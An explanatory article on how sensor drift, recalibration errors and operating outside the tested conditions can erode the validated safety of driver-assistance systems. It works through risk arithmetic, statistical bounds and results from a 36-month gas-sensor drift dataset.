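# Sensor drift and operational-domain expansion: why a validated AI system can become unsafe later

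## What validation covers and how it can lapse

Validation is the testing and analysis a developer uses to judge, before or at release, whether a system is safe enough for a stated use. When an AI system relies on sensors, that judgement holds for particular sensors in a particular state and a particular range of operating conditions. Both can change afterwards. Sensor drift is a gradual change in a sensor's output for the same scene; age, heat, vibration and repair all cause it. Domain expansion is any widening of the range of conditions in which the system operates. Most known cases involve road vehicles, because their cameras and radars are exposed to weather, potholes and repairs over many years.

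Suppose a carmaker tests a driver-assistance system (one that warns, brakes or steers while a human driver remains responsible) on highways, with new cameras, and judges it safe enough to sell. Five years later, a stone cracks one car's windscreen, and the workshop that replaces the glass remounts the camera at a slightly different angle. The owner has meanwhile moved to a city and uses the system there every day, with the same software that the maker tested.

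The maker's result is now weak evidence about this car, because the tests measured the software (*f*) together with the state of its sensors (*s*) and its conditions of use (*W*). They support a claim about the combination (*f*, *s*₀, *W*₀), which is this program reading new sensors on highways. The car is now (*f*, *s*₁, *W*₁), the same program reading changed sensors in a city. People may still apply the result to it because the software is the part with a version number, and that number hasn't changed.

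Identical software can perform differently when its input data changes. A neural network learns from a sample of sensor data, and the usual way of training and testing it depends on the data in service following the same distribution. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, separate the distribution of things in the world (weather, road features, traffic) from the distribution of sensor data (pixels, laser points), which depends on it. The network can receive unfamiliar pixels because the world has changed, or because the sensor has aged while the world stayed the same.

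The car may still be safe in the city, but the evidence for its safety has lapsed. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people at car makers, suppliers and related bodies. They write that a specific level of safety holds only in a clearly specified and tested domain, and that nobody can guarantee any level outside it.

### The operational design domain

That domain is called the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, defines it as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a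 military base, during the day, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a system for access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adopts SAE's definition and treats the ODD as the boundary within which a system has to work properly.

J3016 excludes automatic emergency braking from its classification of driving automation because such systems intervene only momentarily. Their makers also design them for particular conditions, and "ODD" is a convenient name for those conditions too.

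A system has one ODD, however many variables go into it, and it operates as designed only when every variable meets its criterion. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, writes this as logic. The worked example is a system for motorways, with no pedestrians, below 60 km/h:

ODD specification = (road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

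The symbol ∧ means "and". The whole expression is either true or false at any given time and place. On a city street at 40 km/h, with people crossing, the speed condition is true but the other two are false, so the car is outside its ODD.

Shakeri distinguishes the ODD, a written statement about design, from the current operational domain, which is the set of values that hold where the vehicle is now. Domain expansion, in the sense used above, concerns the conditions the car actually meets, whether or not anyone revises the ODD.

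Shakeri suggests a default "permissive assumption", under which a specification allows every value of any attribute it does not mention. This matters for drift because the motorway specification does not mention the condition of the camera, so under this assumption it admits a car with a scratched and misaligned camera as readily as one with a new camera. Shakeri also holds that an ODD belongs to a specific vehicle system and changes whenever that system's sensor setup changes. One could argue that five years of wear is such a change, but the specification on file stays the same when a workshop replaces the glass.

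The other feature is the check that the car is still inside its ODD. Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as comparing the specification with the current conditions as the vehicle's own sensors measure them. A camera that has drifted can therefore corrupt the check as well as the driving. If it misses a pedestrian, the monitor counts the second condition above as satisfied and reports no problem. Shakeri acknowledges that measurement error needs separate treatment and leaves it to later work.

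The boundary of an ODD can differ from the boundary of safe operation. J3016 imposes no requirements on anyone, and SAE notes that makers may draw the ODD's boundary for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, as well as technical ones. A car that leaves its ODD may therefore still be in conditions it can handle. Most of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed wanted a description of a region beyond the ODD where performance is worse but still safe. Conditions inside the ODD may also be untested, because nobody can list every driving situation and testers aim at the essential ones. Heyn and colleagues also found that developers often leave their assumptions about the context undocumented.

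### Three kinds of sensor drift

Measurement science defines drift narrowly. The international vocabulary of metrology, maintained by the joint committee JCGM, defines *instrumental drift* as a continuous or incremental change over time in what an instrument indicates, due to changes in its own measuring properties. A note to the definition excludes changes in the thing measured and in any recognised outside influence. The 2001 entry for *drift* in Electropedia, the electrotechnical vocabulary, adds that the change is generally slow and need not keep to one direction.

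*Response drift* clearly fits this definition. The sensing element or its processing changes, so the same input gives a different reading. For example, as the spring in a bathroom scale weakens, the scale might read a kilo higher for someone whose weight hasn't changed.

A car's perception can also degrade over the years in two further ways that don't change the sensing element itself, and these count as "drift" only in a looser sense. One is *signal-path degradation*, which is wear, dirt or repair material between the sensor and the scene, such as a pitted windscreen in front of a camera or layers of paint on a bumper that covers a radar.

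*Calibration drift* is a change in a sensor's position, angle or timing relative to the values stored in the software. Similarly, a car's wing mirror that has been knocked out of place still gives a sharp picture, but of the wrong piece of road. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Matos, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes extrinsic, temporal and intrinsic calibration. Extrinsic calibration gives a sensor's position and orientation relative to another sensor or to the vehicle, which lets software match a laser point to a pixel. Temporal calibration aligns data streams that arrive at different rates. Intrinsic calibration describes properties of the sensor itself, such as a camera's focal length, so an unrecorded change there is better counted as response drift.

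Small alignment errors matter because their effect grows with distance. According to IHS Markit, a windscreen camera misaligned by one degree is off by 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres (100 × tan 1° ≈ 1.75). That is roughly half the width of a highway lane.

It is much clearer that this can happen than how often it does in ordinary use. *Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* lists calibration mismatch from vibration or thermal shift among the practically relevant failure modes of lidar, the laser scanner that many automated vehicles carry. Autobody News' *Testing Indicates ADAS May Also Drift or Need Calibration After Normal Use* quotes a vendor's claim, from a white paper, that brackets slowly shift or loosen over years of potholes, curbs and harsh weather. That is plausible, but a vendor's white paper is weak evidence of how often it happens.

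Researchers were slow to study lidar faults caused by mounting problems or changes in the sensor's position. Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber (2020), in *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors*, collected 95 publications on lidar faults and their remedies up to the end of 2019. Of these, 46 covered bad environmental conditions such as rain and fog, two covered mounting problems, one covered mechanical damage to the sensor's cover, and none covered a change in the sensor's position.

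Goelles and colleagues group fog, dirt, scratches, shifted mountings and broken components in one classification of sensor faults. Separating them helps when judging whether an old validation still holds.

A sudden failure tends to leave evidence. In one of SAE's examples of a system failure, a camera stops detecting lane markings reliably, and the system shows a warning and disengages. In another, a radar fails, and the system prompts the human to take over. SAE's definition doesn't require a failure to be sudden, so enough drift will eventually count as one. Until then, the drifting sensor keeps delivering plausible data, the system stays on, and there may be no obvious point at which it would issue a warning.

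Fog, or mud that comes off in the next wash, obstructs a sensor temporarily, whereas drift does not clear up by itself. Fog is one of the conditions of use, and a specification can name it. According to SAE, such temporary changes do not always take a system out of its ODD. In one example, a highway system briefly loses sight of the lane lines and steers by its map and the car ahead until the lines return. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US road-safety regulator, makes a similar distinction and covers only permanent and semi-permanent degradation that accumulates. By that distinction, a film of grime that builds up over months counts as drift.

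Replacing the windscreen changes the camera's angle suddenly rather than gradually, but it still belongs with calibration drift. The error persists, the camera still works, and the software keeps using the old calibration values unless someone recalibrates the camera.

### Three routes of domain expansion

Validation can lapse most visibly when an operator decides to expand the conditions in which its system runs, as when a robotaxi company opens a new district, adds freeways or starts driving in the rain. The company must decide where the ODD ends because its automated driving system does the whole driving task within that ODD without relying on a human driver. Heyn and colleagues say much of this work rests on the hope that lessons from building systems for harbours, mines and factory sites will carry over to highways, but they warn that the number of possible scenarios grows formidably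 with that move.

The growth is so steep because, in Shakeri's formalism, the operational domain is a product of attributes, so every relaxed restriction multiplies the combinations. In the motorway example, road type can take three values and pedestrians are either present or absent. Allowing all three road types and pedestrians increases the number of combinations from one to six, and allowing for different weather or darkness would multiply it further.

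Users can also operate a system in places its makers did not design it for. The owner in the city does this by pressing a button, if the car permits it. Under J3016, the driver supervises a driver assistance system, so unless the maker adds a lock, the driver also decides whether the road is suitable. Safety analyses tend to assume that users stay within the intended use. Abrecht and colleagues treat that use as fixed and assume that everyone keeps to it, so they exclude mountain driving in a vehicle developed for highways. That limit is reasonable for a paper on neural networks, but a safety argument that makes the same assumption covers only owners who follow the manual.

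The remaining route is a change in the world inside the old boundary. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which developers had not foreseen and which many detection datasets lack. A network trained on those data would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, and software designed for pedestrians moving at walking pace may then predict the rider's path badly. The ODD specification may not reflect this change. If it doesn't cover scooters, then on the permissive reading they were always allowed. A shift in exposure, meaning the share of driving time or distance spent in each kind of condition, can also change the overall risk, even if none of the conditions is new.

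### "Without any code change"

Strictly, saying that a system became unsafe "without any code change" means that its program and the learned weights of its neural networks are identical to the ones that were validated. Stored calibration values and maps are data that the program reads, so a workshop can recalibrate a camera without changing the code.

In this strict sense, the phrase fits sensor drift exactly. It also fits the owner who uses highway assistance in the city, and the arrival of scooters. But many cars receive software updates over the years, so somebody has to check a given car's version history before claiming that the phrase is true of it.

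A planned expansion, such as opening a new city or adding freeways, usually comes with a software update, often because the new conditions require it. Sometimes the update only changes a boundary on a map, and the driving software is practically the same. Sometimes it includes retrained networks or comes with new sensors. If the crash rate then rises, the cause may be the new roads, the new software, or the combination. If the rate falls, the new software may be offsetting the greater difficulty of the new roads.

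The phrase also doesn't rule out a fault in the software. Code that never changed may still have lacked a check for a misaligned camera, or a lock against use on city streets, when it was validated. Such a gap did no harm while the sensors were new and the car stayed on the highway.

So in every case, investigators need to ask whether the sensor, the conditions, the software, or some mixture of these changed. A crash record alone is often not enough to tell. Suppose the car in the city fails to brake for a cyclist. Its software is the same, but its camera angle and surroundings have both changed. To separate the effects of these two changes, someone would have to run the same software in the two untried combinations, the misaligned camera on the highway and the correctly aligned one in the city.

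## Calculating how risk changes with conditions and sensor range

The car that moved to the city differs from the one its maker tested in both its sensors and its conditions of use, and some fairly simple arithmetic shows how much each could matter. Divide the car's driving into conditions, such as open highway, roadworks and urban junctions. Then multiply the share of driving in each condition by the rate of harmful events there, and add up the results:

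*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the exposure to condition *i*, measured as a share of total distance, *r*ᵢ is the rate of harmful events per kilometre in that condition, and *R* is the overall rate. The shares add up to 1.

The table applies this to an invented driver-assistance system, before and after its owner moves to the city.

| Condition | Events per million km | Share of distance before | Contribution before | Share of distance after | Contribution after |
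|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open highway | 0.1 | 98% | 0.098 | 60% | 0.06 |
| Roadworks | 2 | 2% | 0.04 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Urban junctions | 5 | 0% | 0 | 38% | 1.9 |
| All driving | | 100% | 0.138 | 100% | 2.0 |

The overall rate is about 14 times as high after the move, although the software is the same and performs as well in each condition as it did before. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the system had deteriorated.

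The rate can also rise without any new condition. If roadworks on the highway increase from 2% to 10% of the distance, the total rate rises from 0.138 to 0.29.

Sensor drift changes the rates, not the shares. Suppose that camera wear doubles the rate at urban junctions, from 5 to 10, and does not affect the other two rates. While the car stays on the highway, its total is still 0.138, so no amount of highway driving would reveal the problem. Once the car moves to the city, the total is 3.9 with the worn camera and 2.0 with a new one. A company that tested worn cameras only on the highway and new cameras only in the city would therefore expect 2.0, when the true total with a worn camera is almost twice that.

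### What a clean record can support

Developers can only estimate such rates, and for serious events they may have no recorded failures to work from. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If a system has the same small chance *p* of failing in every kilometre, and the kilometres are independent, its chance of driving *n* kilometres without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a higher failure rate would complete *n* kilometres without failure less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate.

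Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. *n* is then the number of patients in the subgroup, which may be far smaller than the number in the trial.

The same applies to driving conditions. A fleet that has driven 100 million km without a harmful event has a 95% upper bound of 3 events per 100 million km. If roadworks made up 0.1% of that distance, the fleet has driven only 100,000 km in them, so its bound for roadworks is 3 events per 100,000 km, a thousand times higher. If the fleet has never driven in a condition, *n* is zero and there is no upper bound for that condition.

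The strong overall bound doesn't help much if exposure later changes. The clean record is consistent with up to 0.03 events per million km, and all of that risk could come from roadworks. Roadworks make up 0.1% of the distance, so the rate there could be as high as 30 per million km. If they later grow to 10% of the distance, the overall rate could reach 3 per million km, 100 times the original bound, even though no event has occurred.

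Sensor age can count as another condition. If cars with cameras over eight years old account for 0.1% of a fleet's distance, the bound for those cars is again no tighter than 3 in 100,000 km, even if the fleet's total distance is large. Drift also violates the assumption that the chance of failure is constant. If a car's failure rate has climbed steadily from near zero, its rate today is about twice the average over its record.

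A clean record also depends on how well someone looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper in medicine, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before concluding anything from a count of zero. A company would be unlikely to overlook a serious crash, but if it counts near misses from the car's own perception log, it could easily omit one with a pedestrian the camera never detected.

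In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

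A larger fleet of 2,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in under eight months, but only on the roads and in the weather where the company operates. The benchmark is also limited, because it averages over every kind of American road. Kalra and Paddock chose it for vehicles that can drive anywhere a human can, and they note that other levels of automation need other benchmarks. For injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths, they found that a few million failure-free miles could be enough. But a developer would need to drive that many miles again for each condition in which it wanted a separate bound.

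### Stopping distance and detection range

Drift and domain expansion can also combine in a way that makes two harmless changes dangerous together. A car's stopping distance shows how. It is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, plus the distance it covers while braking:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and firm braking of 6 m/s², a car at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) travels 5.6 m before it starts braking and 10.4 m while braking, or 16 m in all. At 65 mph (29.1 m/s) it travels 14.5 m and 70.4 m, or about 85 m. The speed is 2.6 times as high, but the braking distance is nearly seven times as long because it grows with the square of the speed.

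Suppose the car's forward sensor could detect a stopped vehicle at 150 m when it was new, and wear has cut this to 80 m. That is still five times the distance the car needs to stop in town, but it is 5 m too short on a freeway. Because a braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows, the car would still be going about 17 mph when it hit the stopped vehicle.

Sensor wear or freeway driving alone would have been fine, but together they were unsafe. If the maker validated the system in town and the operator later added freeways, the two changes could each pass a separate review.

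The minimum detection ranges in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, are based on the same physics but with gentler braking, at 5 m/s². A manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 m for a system that drives at up to 60 km/h, 90 m for 100 km/h, and 150 m for 130 km/h. Interpolating between these values gives a maximum speed of about 93 km/h (58 mph) for a range of 80 m, and a minimum range of about 99 m for 65 mph. The worn sensor therefore falls short by 19 m rather than 5 m. The regulation also requires the system to reduce its maximum speed when its actual detection range shrinks, but this helps only if the system can measure the loss.

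Weather changes the deceleration in the formula. If a wet road halves it to 3 m/s², the car at 65 mph needs about 155 m to stop, which is more than even the new sensor's range. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, describes a similar problem with following distances. A gap that is safe on a dry road can become too short as soon as rain begins, and the car needs time to widen it. Until then, its safety depends on whether it could still avoid the vehicle in front if that vehicle braked hard.

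City driving requires less sensor range than freeway driving but a wider field of view. At 25 mph, a car needs 16 m to stop. If another car is approaching from a side road at the same speed and will reach the junction at the same moment, it is 16 m to the side when the first car has to react, which puts it 45 degrees from straight ahead. On a freeway, a car 85 m ahead in the next lane is only about 2 degrees from straight ahead. A narrow long-range sensor that works well on the freeway could therefore miss the crossing car completely.

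For pedestrians, recognition matters more than sensor range. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers only 2 m in those 1.4 seconds, so they may still be on the pavement when the car must start reacting. The system must recognise a pedestrian among parked cars and street furniture, and predict that this one will step into the road.

The highway task is much narrower under UNECE's regulation. The system must sense the road ahead across its own lane and the adjacent lanes. It may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it must still avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, but that is a much simpler test than a busy junction.

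A worn side camera may therefore be harmless on the freeway but matter a great deal in town. The opposite is true of a long-range sensor that has lost half its range, so which domain is harder depends on the sensor.

### A bound on error in a new domain

All of this needs a failure rate for each condition, which a developer does not have for conditions its system has never met. Machine-learning theorists have studied a version of this problem, asking how far a classifier's error in one domain limits its error in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, it is:

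error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence measures how much the two domains' input distributions differ in ways that could affect classifiers of the kind in use. Any two such classifiers disagree with each other at some rate in the old domain and at some rate in the new one. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates that any pair can produce. The other quantity, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single such classifier can achieve across both domains.

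The proof compares the developer's classifier with that best joint classifier, *h*\*. In the new domain, the developer's classifier can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the new domain can exceed their rate in the old one by at most half the divergence. In the old domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates to half the divergence gives the bound.

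Estimating the divergence requires no labels, so a company can record images in a new city and compare them with its old ones without paying anyone to mark the pedestrians. One way to approximate a divergence of this type is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If the classifier does badly, the domains look alike to classifiers of that kind.

But λ depends on the right answers in the new domain, and Ben-David and colleagues state explicitly that their bound is relative to λ. If no classifier of the chosen kind works well in both domains, a low error in the old domain does not guarantee a low error in the new one.

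In *Lecture 2*, which covers related bounds, Tian (2024) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, from posterior drift, a change in the right answer for a given input. A pitted windscreen mostly causes covariate shift by making the images hazier, which a comparison of unlabelled images could detect. A camera that has turned slightly can cause posterior drift. Its images look as normal as before, but an object in the middle of the picture may now be in the next lane, which changes the right answer to "is there something in my lane?" Comparing unlabelled images could easily miss this. If the same image requires "yes" from the old camera position and "no" from the new one, no classifier that uses only the image can be right about both, so λ goes up.

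Even when λ is small, the bound is far too loose for a claim about rare accidents. Its allowance for sampling error depends on the number of unlabelled images and the richness of the family of classifiers, measured by its VC dimension. With a million images from each domain and a VC dimension of 10, which is tiny for a neural network, the allowance at 95% confidence is still about 7 percentage points, whereas a safety claim might concern one harmful event in a million kilometres. The bound also applies to misclassified images rather than crashes. A misclassified image usually doesn't cause a crash, and a crash may have causes outside the classifier.

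The theory is therefore more useful for listing what has to hold than for producing numbers. It assumes that the samples fairly represent both domains and that some classifier of the chosen kind does well in both. A developer cannot confirm the second assumption without labelled data from the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues partly address this by combining a small labelled sample from that domain with the large old one and weighting each. The more weight the new sample gets, the less the result depends on the divergence and λ. This works for common errors, but a small sample will probably contain no rare ones, so the developer must again rely on the rule of three.

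### Reusing a record of safe driving

Conservative Bayesian inference uses the whole vehicle's record rather than its classifier's error. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which describes how likely the assessor thinks each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the evidence. When the record shows no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a prior in full detail. In the conservative version, the assessor provides a few statements they can defend, and the calculation uses whichever prior fits those statements and gives the least favourable result.

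Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to automated cars. In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident before any road test that the car's fatality rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of belief sits just above the human rate, where a clean record has the most trouble ruling it out. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then:

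θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Here θ is the prior confidence of 90%, ε is the developer's very low target rate, and *p* is the human rate. The result reaches 95% after 69 million miles, compared with 275 million for the classical method. If θ is only 10%, it takes 476 million miles, so the required distance depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence. The comparison with the classical figure is loose because the classical method limits the chance that an unsafe car would produce a clean record, while the Bayesian method gives the probability that the car is safe.

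Zhao and colleagues then consider moving the same car from City A to City B. Their calculation adds one number, φ, the assessor's confidence that the fatality rate in City B is no worse than in City A. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles in City A without a death. If φ is 100%, those miles count in full and the car needs no further testing in City B. If φ is 99%, it needs to drive about 19 million miles there without a death, and if φ is 80%, about 170 million.

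Zhao and colleagues explain that City B needs 170 million miles, when City A needed only 69 million, because the assessor starts with different beliefs about the two cities. The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its design goal in City A, but has said only that City B is probably no worse than City A. An assessor who could defend the same 90% confidence for City B directly would need no more than 69 million miles there. Faced with the higher figure, an assessor might prefer to discard the old record and start again, but Zhao and colleagues say that discarding knowledge may be unwise.

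A longer clean record in City A can eventually lower confidence that the car is safe in City B. With φ at 80%, the assessor allows a 20% chance that City B is more dangerous. In the least favourable case, the car is almost perfect in City A and slightly too dangerous in City B. An almost perfect car is the most likely to produce a very long clean record, so each extra clean mile in City A makes this case more credible relative to the alternatives.

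Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tie φ to exposure in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They consider a car that drives in one city with unchanged software, first in winter and then in summer. They describe each season by how often each driving scenario occurs, much like the exposure shares above. In their example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they take as grounds for a φ of 90%. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add less and less.

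The exact figures call for some caution because the paper omits its proof. It reports a worst-case confidence of about 0.90 after 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer ones without a failure. A less favourable prior, which puts 10% of its weight on a car that never fails in winter but fails slightly too often in summer, meets all the stated constraints and gives about 0.85. This correction doesn't change the general lesson that old evidence counts for much less in new conditions.

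### Whether anyone can check the assumptions in advance

Both papers treat each mile or scenario as an independent trial with a constant chance of failure within each city or season, and both rely on φ. But φ compares two failure rates, and nobody has measured the one in the new conditions. An assessor can use weather and traffic statistics to show that adverse scenarios are rarer in summer, but not that their list of adverse scenarios is complete. For example, summer might bring fewer wet roads but many more electric scooters. The step from 14% and 9% to a confidence of 90% is also a judgement, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave a more formal link to future work.

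*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Only deployment at scale can remove the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deployment on the basis of high confidence.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have worked on what they call confidence bootstrapping, a way to manage this circularity. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they argue that the practice is inevitable and offer a method for limiting the risk. The company deploys in stages and uses the clean record so far to support a claim about a limited amount of future driving, rather than the car's whole life. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the aim as containing risk early on while safe operation makes the predictions more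 precise.

As a simplified example, suppose a developer is 90% sure that its car has no dangerous fault and assumes the worst about the other 10%. It can be only 90% confident of completing the first stage without a failure. After one clean stage, it can be at least 97% confident about another stage of the same length, and after ten, at least 99.6% confident about the eleventh. Confidence rises because a fault serious enough to cause a failure in the next stage would probably have caused one already.

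This is a good reply for planned expansion. Any company that enters a new city assumes something about how its old record applies there, and it is better to write that assumption down and put few people at risk while testing it. The early stages still carry risk, and some of it falls on other road users who haven't agreed to it. The method also needs someone to control the stages, and nobody does when an owner starts using highway assistance in the city and goes straight to full exposure.

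Staging helps less with sensor drift, because the calculation assumes that the car in the eleventh stage is as good as it was in the first ten. An assessor may have good reasons to think a new city is no more dangerous than the old one, but it is much harder to argue that an eight-year-old camera is no worse than a new one. In Zhao and colleagues' model, with 90% prior confidence in the original car, the old record supports no claim once φ falls to 10% or below. A workshop can raise φ by checking and correcting the camera's alignment, but recalibration doesn't remove pits from the windscreen.

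## Fixed models tested on later data: gas sensors and breast screening

Researchers can sometimes measure whether an old sensor is as good as a new one, so an assessor doesn't always have to guess. They freeze a model, keep feeding it data from the same installation, and compare its answers with the truth over months. If its accuracy falls, the cause must lie in the data.

Testing a fixed model on later data captures real drift, so researchers don't have to simulate how a sensor ages. But other changes over the same months can also lower the model's accuracy, even if the sensor works perfectly. For example, a clinic may see more older patients, or a factory may switch to a new solvent. Researchers also need the right answer for each later measurement. That is easy to get when they have released a known gas into a chamber, but finding out whether a woman has breast cancer can take years.

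Cars rarely provide such a record, because their makers update the software and usually lack correct labels for everyday driving. Gas sensing and breast screening provide better records.

### An electronic nose over 36 months

A metal-oxide gas sensor is a heated film whose electrical resistance changes when a gas reacts with its surface. Each type of sensor responds to many gases, but to some more strongly than others. A program can therefore identify a gas from the pattern of responses across several sensors. Engineers call the sensors and program together an electronic nose.

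These sensors drift partly because they age, as years of heat alter the film. Poisoning also contributes, when molecules stay on the surface after fresh air has flushed the gas away. *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift* (Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen, 2020) describes the change that gas causes in the sensor as irreversible, so even normal use wears it out. Humidity and temperature also affect the reading, although they fall outside the metrologists' narrow definition of drift.

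Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012), in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, recorded one array of 16 such sensors over three years under tightly controlled conditions. For each measurement, a computer fed one of six gases, such as ammonia or ethanol, into a small chamber at a concentration from 5 to 1,000 parts per million. The team summarised each sensor's response in eight numbers describing how far the resistance moved and how quickly it rose and fell, so each of the 13,910 measurements consists of 128 numbers.

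UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) divides its measurements into ten batches by month. It gives January 2007 as the start of recording, but the repository's page for an extended version gives January 2008, which fits a 36-month record ending in February 2011 much better.

The team caused some of the drift on purpose. According to Warner and colleagues, it exposed the sensors to interfering chemicals between batches. Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, report that it also left a five-month gap to contaminate the sensors. The dataset is therefore better evidence of how drift affects a classifier than of how fast sensors drift in a factory.

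The task is easy within a single batch. The repository lists results for support vector machines, a standard type of classifier that draws boundaries between classes. The test was tenfold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of a batch, testing on the rest, and repeating until every tenth has been tested on. Accuracy was 98.9% to 100% in each of the first nine batches.

Accuracy across batches is much lower. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (2015) reports results for a support vector machine trained only on batch 1. The table shows these results beside those of Warner and colleagues, who for each test trained a new neural network on all the earlier batches.

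| Test batch | Months | Trained once, on batch 1 | Retrained on all earlier batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–4 and 8–10 | 74.4% | – |
| 3 | 11–13 | 61.0% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 50.9% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 16 | 18.3% | 97.4% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 28.3% | 95.9% |
| 7 | 21 | 28.8% | 79.2% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 20.1% | 83.9% |
| 9 | 24 and 30 | 34.3% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 36 | 34.5% | 73.7% |

By month 16, the frozen classifier was hardly better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time with six gases. The same method had scored almost 99% within batch 1.

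Drift probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Drift alone might be expected to make accuracy lowest at the end, but it was 18% in month 16 and 34% in month 36. The mix of gases and concentrations also varied between batches, and batches 3, 4 and 5 contain no toluene at all. So even in a laboratory, what the sensors were exposed to changed along with the sensors themselves. To check the effect of time in another way, Warner and colleagues left toluene out, trained networks on one batch at a time and tested each on all the others. Average accuracy fell as the gap between the training and test batches grew.

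The two columns of results come from different methods and sets of gases, so the difference between them only roughly measures what retraining achieves. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* provides a closer comparison, in which support vector machines trained on the immediately preceding batch averaged 68%, against 39% for the one trained on batch 1.

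Classifiers trained and tested within a later batch were almost perfect, so the later signals still contained enough information to separate the gases. The frozen classifier failed because its decision boundaries no longer matched the signals.

A developer who shuffled all ten batches together before testing could miss the problem. Each test measurement would then have close neighbours from the same month in the training data, whereas a classifier in service is trained only on earlier data. Schaller and colleagues found that ordinary cross-validation overstates performance under drift, and that several published correction methods fail when all the test data were collected after the training data.

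Drift can even raise a test score. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) examines a different set of recordings, made over 16 months in a wind tunnel. The experimenters had clustered the recordings of each gas in time, so the date of a measurement helped predict the gas. Because the sensors' baseline drifted over the same period, a classifier could often identify the gas from readings taken before any gas reached the sensors. Earlier papers that used these recordings therefore very likely overestimated their classifiers' accuracy.

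*Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) tests a new method on the same 36-month dataset and, following earlier practice, reports each method's result for the gas on which it performs best. That may be fair for ranking methods, but anyone relying on a gas alarm would want to know the result for the gas on which it performs worst.

### How far retraining and voting help

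Vergara and colleagues proposed an ensemble that combines weighted votes from classifiers from different periods, and they report that it copes well with drift. Liu and Tang (2013), in *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, tested how long this lasts. They trained classifiers on the first five batches, fixed the weights, and tested the ensemble on the last five. At first it did nearly as well as any weighting could, but then it got worse. When they instead predicted how each weight should change over time, accuracy still fell, but more slowly.

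Warner and colleagues gave their network a summary of labelled samples from the earlier batches, in order, so that it could learn how the sensors were changing. This raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 88.2%. Its accuracy in month 36 was 76%, the highest of the four methods they compared. Although the network had learned from labelled data up to month 30, it was still wrong about one measurement in four six months later.

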